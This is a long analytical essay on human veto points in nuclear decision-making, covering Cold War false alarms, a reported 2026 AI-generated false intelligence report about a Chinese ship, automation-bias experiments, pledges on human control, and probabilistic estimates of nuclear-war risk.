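A delay helps only if somebody uses it to stop a mistake. A veto point is a place in a procedure where a person can do that, provided four conditions hold. The person needs the authority to stop or at least delay the next step, independent information that did not pass through the system that made the mistake, and enough time to examine that information and act on it. The person must also be willing to act, even against a superior, a checklist or a machine that is usually right.

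The duty officers of June 1980 met all four conditions. They could report that there was no attack, they could read the sensors directly, and they had a few minutes and good reasons to doubt the warning. Petrov had the authority to judge a warning, a little time and the will to reject it, but almost no independent information. If Ketov's account of B-59 is right, Arkhipov saw the American signals himself, was willing to contradict the captain, and gained a few seconds because a stairway was blocked. It is unclear whether he could have overruled the captain. Perroots had the authority, time and will to leave the American alert level alone during Able Archer, but he was poorly informed, so his good decision was partly luck. The commander at Volk Field had the authority and the will, got his information by telephone, and had just enough time because the interceptors were still on the ground.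 In the usual account of the 1995 rocket alarm, Yeltsin had full authority and was willing to wait, and the radars supplied new information before his time ran out.

Willingness is probably the hardest of the four to guarantee. An officer who dismisses a real attack could cause his country to lose its bombers, while one who passes on a false alarm can hope that somebody further up will catch it. Everyone in the chain therefore has a reason to leave the veto to the next person.

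### Before and after the president's order

An American president can order a launch without anyone's consent, so the people who act after the order have little chance to correct it. Launch crews work in pairs, which prevents one officer from firing alone, but they can't tell from checking the codes whether the warning behind the order was true.

Officers must refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and would offer other options. This duty is a safeguard against a president who wants to attack without cause. It would do much less against a bad AI assessment, because retaliating against a supposed nuclear attack would look lawful to everyone who believed the assessment.

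The Air Force has discouraged crews from questioning launch orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. In 1974, during the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before they carried out an unusual order from the White House. He had no legal authority to stop such an order, and nobody tested whether the commanders would have obeyed him.

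Most of the useful veto points come before the president decides. Warning crews can report a fault, the NORAD commander can express no confidence in an alarm, and advisers on the conference call can argue for waiting. An AI planner would speed up or summarise the work of these same people.

A president can bypass these veto points by asking a chatbot directly. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter to President Trump from two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They cited press reports that he spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The details depend on those reports and are uncertain. If they are right, the question was about how people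 would react, which no sensor can check, and no analyst or officer reviewed the answer before the president read it.

### The Chinese ship incident of spring 2026

In 2026 an AI error reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military, warning that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept it.

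CNN relied on four unnamed sources, who did not all confirm the same details. In the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described the plans to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Ynet's retelling, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), attributes the accounts of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, which makes the evidence look stronger than it was.

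According to Ynet, the error arose when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

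CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only shortly before the planned boarding. They found that an analyst had used AI to produce the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

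The standard format probably made the error harder to notice. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the format made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer might have asked where the analysis came from if it had arrived as a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but would have assumed that an analyst had already asked this about a normal report.

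### Official responses, and how close it came

No official has publicly confirmed or denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defense official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments".

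IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter from three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. The senators wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and an earlier strike in Iran, and to find out whether the government had kept other failures secret. They were particularly worried that AI errors in intelligence might prompt "a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary". In a late October letter, Raskin and Garcia said the incident could easily have led to war with China and asked for a closed briefing by 11 November. Both letters rely on press reports of the incident, so they do not corroborate it.

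If CNN's account is accurate, the final check met all four conditions. Commanders could cancel the boarding, the underlying intelligence still existed, somebody was willing to question a report that others had accepted, and the cargo ship's slow speed left time to do so. But Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that nobody has explained how officials discovered the error, so it is unclear whether a standard review caught it or one curious officer happened to ask for the original intelligence.

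The incident was a close call for a confrontation at sea, but only a distant nuclear near miss by the standard applied to the Cold War cases. It was not a nuclear alert, and none of the sources described any change in the readiness of nuclear forces. Nuclear use would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and a leader to choose to use a nuclear weapon.

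An earlier mistake about a Chinese ship ended without violence. In 1993 the United States insisted that the *Yinhe*, a container ship bound for the Middle East, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals, and China was furious. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because China had agreed to the inspection, whereas in 2026 the Americans were preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a regional war. The *Yinhe* incident does show that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI.

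Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a similar point to Keating. She said there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

The ship incident also provides little evidence about erratic recommendations, because the chatbot supplied a false fact and people decided what to do about it. Nobody has reported whether the chatbot would have given the same answer if asked again, so the error could have been rare or one it would have repeated every time. An error rate can't be calculated from this one known failure, because the number of correct reports that analysts produced in the same way is not public.

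The incident is still good evidence that an AI error can get past the people between an analyst and an aircrew. A president with six minutes to decide could not have relied on the check that stopped the error.

In the earlier strike in the senators' letter, no check worked. On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States bombed an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data that had probably gone into Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which would make it an input error. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance, and many people could have shared the reviewing, but that pace leaves little time to recheck old intelligence. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again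 before making a recommendation.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Keating thinks the ship incident looks like a textbook case. It may be one, but nobody has reported whether the analyst had contrary evidence or had nothing else to check.

Experiments can separate these possibilities. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable. The gauges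 were the equivalent of raw sensor data, which suggests that giving people such data won't expose every AI error.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be, and both affected the results.

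People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact size of the effect.

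Bad AI advice can mislead even experts, though experience helps. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

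*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested something closer to a decision about killing. Participants saw a rapid series of images, told enemies from civilians, and then decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave its opinion after each first answer. It disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decisions in more than half of those cases, which made them considerably less accurate. The participants were university students and online volunteers, who have much less reason than a trained officer to trust their own first answer.

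### Language models and fluent explanations

Language models add a fluent explanation to their advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice.

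The trial was small, and half of its recommendations contained errors, a far higher rate than anyone would tolerate in a warning centre. That high rate could mean the trial understates the problem. A doctor who sees several odd diagnoses in an hour has reason to become suspicious, but an officer whose AI planner has given sensible recommendations for two years has had almost no practice at spotting its errors.

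*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that a well-argued case for a strike would persuade people whether or not it was right, and that cleaning up a model's inconsistencies before an officer sees them would remove a useful warning sign. The second use of AI in the ship incident may have had that effect.

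There is strong evidence that people, including some with relevant training, often follow bad automated advice. The evidence is much weaker on how often nuclear warning officers would do so. No published experiment has tested them under realistic pressure with a language model that fails very rarely. The officers of 1980 distrusted their computers, and the aversion that Horowitz and Kahn found among some participants could lead people to ignore a correct warning.

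### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In two shootdowns during the 2003 Iraq war, automation bias combined with poor information and very little time. The American Patriot air defence system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be diving at the battery.

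The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They had the authority to hold fire, but lacked independent information and most of the time they needed. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery did not yet have the communications equipment that would have linked it to the wider air picture. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, so they had little preparation for spotting false alarms.

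On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the screens showed what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready. The officer did not intend to authorise a launch, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

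A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its crews were "trained to trust the system's software". This made sense against missiles, because the system had been built for heavy attacks in which people would react too slowly, and it engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because nearly everything on the screen was friendly, the crews' trust in the software became dangerous.

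Human judgement can also be worse than the machine's. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. A veto point depends on a person examining the evidence, and the crew misread it under stress.

### What states have promised

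Governments have made several commitments about human control, which differ in how much of the process they cover. The most quoted came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement that China's leader had made with the United States. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not specifically address warning, planning or advice.

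In an earlier, broader commitment, the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" covers at least some advice. In October 2024 the Biden administration also barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from those actions, in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, its main directive on military and intelligence uses of AI.

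Two months later, Congress included a policy statement in the annual defense law that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The law also lists the working of the weapons and the validation of orders as safeguards to protect. It does not directly cover how the president reaches the decision.

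In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. The resolution does not bind states, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, opposed it.

| Commitment | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
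| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Human control | Human involvement in actions "critical to informing" the decision | Political |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control | No specific promise | Political |
| US defense law, 2024 | Human action to carry out the president's decision | Only the general aim of protecting nuclear safeguards | Statement of policy in statute |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control | Human oversight of command systems that include AI | Recommendation |

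In 2026 American policy moved towards faster adoption of AI. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. Schuler notes that the strategy includes decision support, from planning campaigns to executing strikes. The Pentagon still has principles that require its AI to be traceable and reliable and its personnel to exercise judgement. But CNN found that organisations use different tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. The administration has also revoked National Security Memorandum 25, which the three senators criticised in their letter about the ship.

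*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the current head of STRATCOM as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. This use is compatible with the Biden–Xi statement and the defense law, since neither forbids AI analysis. It could also be compatible with the 2022 pledge, as long as a person is involved at some point, but none of these commitments specifies what that person must be able to see.

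### Whether a human decision is enough

There is a good case for treating the human decision as the essential barrier. A machine with launch authority could turn one error into a nuclear strike, while a person can telephone somebody, wait or refuse to believe the screen. People can also respond to unanticipated faults, such as those involved in many of the Cold War alarms. A president would be extremely reluctant to order a strike, and no leader has launched nuclear weapons because of a warning. On this view, a pledge that covers only the launch decision is valuable because it rules out the worst arrangement, and governments can agree on it without revealing how their warning systems work.

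Critics reply that the decision means little if the person sees only what the machine shows. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. The magazine's sources said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described such systems as tools for analysts. If the magazine's account is right, a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because a human already approved every strike.

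Careful reading is no substitute for independent information. Suppose that one in 20 AI-written reports is false, and that false reports look exactly like true ones. After an officer studies a report for an hour, the chance that it is false is still 5%, and it stays at 5% if three more officers read the same page. Now suppose that the officer can check the original intelligence, and that this check exposes nine in ten false reports and never leads him to reject a true one. Among the reports that pass, the share of false ones is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.95), or about 0.5%.

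The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because those who emphasise the human decision focus mostly on authority and willingness, and critics mostly on information and time. A person can reasonably want a firm ban on automated launch and still think it would leave most of the problem of bad advice unsolved. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that human launch authority will be meaningful only if agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

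How much real judgment the decision-maker can exercise depends on the situation. A commander deciding whether to board a ship can demand the original intercepts and wait a day. A president on a conference call depends on what staff have already checked, so if no one at a lower level was in a position to stop a bad recommendation, it is very hard for the president to make up for that.

Kimball warns that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of the plans behind nuclear decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Staff who write a war plan in peacetime have months to examine it, far more than anyone has during an alarm, but they get no warning that something is wrong. If an AI planner's mistake gets into one of the prepared options, it could stay there until a president has six minutes to choose among them.

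## Tail risk: what a small error rate adds up to

A busy command staff could ask an AI planner a thousand questions a year. If the planner gives one erratic recommendation in every thousand answers, the staff would receive one a year on average. Whether that is a nuisance or a serious danger depends on how often the people who should stop a bad recommendation fail to do so. Tail risk, the part of total expected harm that comes from very rare, very severe outcomes, can build up from errors that look negligible one at a time.

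### The basic model

The yearly rate of failures is a product of three numbers:

yearly rate = consultations per year × chance of an erratic recommendation × chance that every check misses it

If the rate r stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in T years is 1 − exp(−rT), which is close to rT when rT is small. At 1% a year, the chance is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, where the rT approximation would give 100%.

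The inputs in this example are invented. A staff consults its AI planner 1,000 times a year, and one answer in 1,000 is erratic, so the staff receives one erratic recommendation a year on average. Each recommendation goes through three checks before anyone acts on it, and each check misses one bad recommendation in 100. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same bad recommendation one time in a million. The chance of such a failure is therefore one in a million per year, or 0.005% over 50 years.

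Now suppose that 5% of the time the three checks share a weakness, perhaps because all three officers rely on the same faulty summary. In those cases, three checks are no better than one. The chance that every check misses becomes 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005. The yearly rate rises about 500-fold, to one in 2,000, and the chance over 50 years rises to about 2.5%.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness, so making each check ten times better would cut the risk only tenfold. If the checks were independent, the same improvement would cut it a thousandfold. The shared weakness adds proportionally less risk when the checks are poor to begin with. If each check missed one recommendation in ten, it would raise the risk only sixfold.

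In this model, a failure means people act on the advice. The result could be a nuclear strike or a dispersal of bombers that the adversary never notices.

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

The model treats every consultation alike, but a warning is much more believable when people already expect an attack. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99% of real attacks and in 0.1% of cases without one. If the chance of an attack before the alarm is p, then by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance afterwards is 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

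On a quiet night, the chance of an attack before any alarm might be one in a million. Out of 100 million such nights, about 100 would involve an attack, and the alarm would sound for 99 of them. There would also be about 100,000 false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of an attack at about 0.1%. In a severe crisis, the chance before any alarm might be 1 in 100. Out of 100,000 such occasions, the alarm would sound for 990 real attacks and there would be 99 false alarms, so the chance of an attack after an alarm would be about 91%.

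A second sensor also helps less in a crisis. If an independent sensor of the same quality showed nothing, the 91% would fall to about 9%, which would still frighten a president with a few minutes to decide.

An AI planner could do harm here even if its advice never mentions missiles. Suppose the real chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, but the planner wrongly persuades a leader that it is 1 in 100. If the sensors then produce one of their usual false alarms, the leader should believe an attack is about 9% likely, but will instead believe it is 91% likely.

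Cold War procedure strengthened this effect. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to trigger that warning. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors, so during a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. If a similar rule applied today and an AI planner wrote the intelligence assessment, an error in that assessment could supply one of the two indications.

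*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses Bayesian reasoning to model when an intelligence analyst should warn leaders. The analyst has to balance false alerts against missed ones and allow for the time leaders need to respond.

### What a clean record can prove

Testers and historians both have to estimate the rate of failures that have not happened. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

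For an AI planner, 3,000 clean test runs would show that the rate of erratic recommendations is below about one in 1,000. At 1,000 consultations a year, that would still allow about one a year. Showing that the staff should expect fewer than one in a century would take about 300,000 clean runs. A single failure in n runs would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of similar prompts are not. Jensen and colleagues note that answers within one scenario of their nuclear benchmark are correlated, so they treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in their escalation tests. If a tester counted 10,000 such answers as independent, the limit would be 0.03%. But the answers came from only 76 scenarios, which puts the limit at 3/76, or about 4%. Up to 4% of similar scenarios might therefore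 still lead the model to recommend using nuclear weapons.

The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and GPT-5.2's nearly clean record in the same benchmark did not carry over to Touchent's game. When a new version of the model is released, trials of earlier versions no longer count.

By December 2026, 81 years had passed without nuclear weapons being used in war. If each year counts as one trial, the yearly risk is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. That is a weak limit, since a risk of 3.7% a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not within two decades. The record is also weak evidence for choosing between lower figures. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 44% if the yearly risk is 1% and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower figure.

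Treating the years as equal trials is also a simplification. Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who has campaigned for formal studies of nuclear risk, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years covered by his chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which counts from 1955. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

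### Estimates from chains of events

Most estimates of the chance of nuclear war multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to it. An early estimate, by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), covers only some of these steps. They combined a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning in a crisis, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is not a yearly risk of war, because Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur.

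The danger in such a model comes from alarms that officers cannot resolve before they must decide. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted this part of the earlier work, assume that the chance of an alarm lasting longer than w minutes is exp(−w/y), where y is the average time needed to resolve one. Suppose that a country has 150 alarms a year, that officers take two minutes on average to resolve each, and that a crisis lasts 30 days. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm during the crisis is about 8% if officers have ten minutes to decide, and about 64% if they have five. These inputs are partly invented, but they show how a figure like 50% can arise from alarms that are each easy to dismiss.

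Hellman published his first estimate in 2008. He considered only one route to war, a crisis involving Cuba, and put the yearly risk of a full-scale nuclear war by that route at between 0.02% and 0.5%. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout he wrote for students, gives the steps:

- Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, which is 6% a year. They were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later plan for American missile defences in Eastern Europe.
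- One of the three did start a crisis, so he multiplied by one third and got 2% a year.
- He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%.
- He used the same range for the chance that the first use would lead to full-scale war.

Together, Hellman's first two steps amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. The number of potential triggers doesn't affect this result, because if he had found six, he would have multiplied 12% by one sixth and reached the same 2%. One event is a very small sample, and a standard statistical interval shows that it is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

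The third step relies on the opinions of people who were there. Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1%. Hellman set aside Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers did not know about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too confident, but it does not show that 10% is the right minimum. With Bundy's 1%, the low end of the final estimate would be 0.002% a year.

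Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war, but that holds only if his inputs for the Cuban route are not too high. His later estimates are higher and simpler. In his 2020 comments on a National Research Council study, he argued that 10% a year is almost certainly too high, since the chance of getting through 60 years would then be less than 1 in 500, and that 0.1% seemed too low. That left an estimate of about 1% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. The record supports his case against 10%, but his case against 0.1% is mostly intuition. He found that figure implausible because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war.

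### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a disaster. In theirs, a false alarm has to look serious enough to reach the national leader, who then has to decide to fire. They took the frequency of false alarms from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, when conferences over possible threats ranged from 43 to 255 a year. They assumed that the most likely rate of crises was one every 50 years and that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. Because many inputs were uncertain, they gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

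If leaders might fire on a false alarm even in calm times, the median yearly risk was 0.9% and the mean 2%. If they might do so only in a crisis, the median was 0.3% and the mean 1%. The means are higher because a minority of runs produced very large risks. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 7% in the first case and from 0.001% to 5% in the second.

In the first case, about half of the mean risk came from crises. Under the model's inputs, crises would take up only about 14 hours in an average year, so an hour of crisis was hundreds of times more dangerous than an ordinary hour. An AI planner might be consulted mostly in calm times and do well then, but each consultation during a crisis would carry far more danger.

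The weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire. No leader has ever done so, so Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updated on the cases without a launch. After n such cases, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had reached a leader in this way, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the average is one in three, which seems very high for a decision any leader would dread. They acknowledge that the method is better at giving a range than a best estimate, and that this problem is most obvious for this input.

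They also note that their model leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would make its risk estimate too low. Their check against history was weak. They assumed that the current procedures had been in place for 37 years, which by the same logic as the rule of three allows a yearly risk of up to 8%.

### Asking the experts

Surveys can estimate the risk without an explicit model, although respondents may have one in mind. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over the period.

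The experts' figure covers every cause and every country, yet it is lower than either median that Barrett and colleagues found for false alarms between two countries. A launch that killed fewer than 10 million people would not count toward the experts' figure, but this probably explains little of the gap. Participants who saw less risk cited the long record of deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most nuclear states. Those who saw more cited current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and new military technology.

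Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and nobody can score their answers yet. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years and often concern fairly common events, so their record is only limited evidence of skill on this question.

Even short-range forecasts differ widely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected forecasts from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this happening within a year at 16% in early October, and another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5% in mid-November. Some of the difference may be due to events in the six weeks between the forecasts.

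In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren used Bayes' rule to estimate in retrospect how likely nuclear war had been over a 66-year period, whether through a crisis, an accident or misperception, or a conventional war. He put the chance at more than 50%, which is equivalent to a little over 1% a year.

| Estimate | Outcome | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Severe false alarm, given launch on warning | Model of the warning sequence with NORAD data | About 50% per lengthy crisis |
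| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | Four-step chain | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Fault tree with simulated inputs | Median 0.3% or 0.9% a year |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war by three routes | Bayesian estimate from history | Over 50% in 66 years |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | Survey | 5%, or about 0.25% a year |
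| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | Survey | 1%, or about 0.05% a year |

None of these estimates includes an explicit term for erratic AI advice. Several fall between 0.1% and 1% a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they draw on the same few events, especially the Cuban missile crisis.

### Whether invented numbers are better than none

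A sceptic can fairly object that a product of guesses is still a guess. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says that a reliable risk analysis needs a realistic and in principle complete account of how the present could lead to the outcome. Nobody has such an account for nuclear war, and a new technology such as an AI planner could add unlisted routes to it.

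Even someone who claims total ignorance has to make a starting assumption. A person who knows nothing about whether a nuclear explosion in Ukraine would lead to a large war might put the chance at 50–50. Peter Scoblic and Josh Rosenberg reply in an online discussion that one could instead list many possible outcomes, such as a single accident or a war confined to one battlefield, one region or Ukraine. Treating all of these as equally likely would make a large war look improbable. The fault tree's one-in-three chance of a launch also depends more on the starting assumption than on the single case from 1995.

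The argument for using numbers anyway is that people can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Hellman adds that even a crude estimate can be useful if the possible answers are far enough apart, since a yearly risk of one in 100 million would need no action and a yearly risk of 1% would need a great deal.

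Invented inputs are also more reliable for comparing options than for predicting a total. In the basic model, halving the error rate halves the risk whatever the other numbers are, and the warning about shared weaknesses holds whenever the separate checks are good. The total of one failure in 2,000 years is not reliable in the same way, because it depends on the invented numbers.

### What near misses prove

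Hellman compares each year without a nuclear war to a coin that lands on tails. Tails is reassuring if the coin falls flat at once, but not if it first teeters on its edge, as he thinks it did in 1962. He also cites Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed between ten and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Tyre failures had already punctured tanks repeatedly, so the lack of earlier fatal crashes was misleading.

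People who trust the safeguards can describe the same kind of evidence as a long series of successful tests. The number of near misses alone can't settle the disagreement, because more near misses mean both more danger and more evidence that the safeguards work, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year for 40 years, and officers stop them all. By the rule of three, at most about 7.5% of such alarms would get through, so the yearly risk is at most about 7.5%. With ten alarms a year, officers would have stopped 400, and at most about 0.75% would get through, but there would be ten chances a year, so the limit on the yearly risk would again be about 7.5%.

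Similarly, when Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms in their model, the risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms, because with fewer past alarms there was less evidence that the system would keep the next one from reaching a leader.

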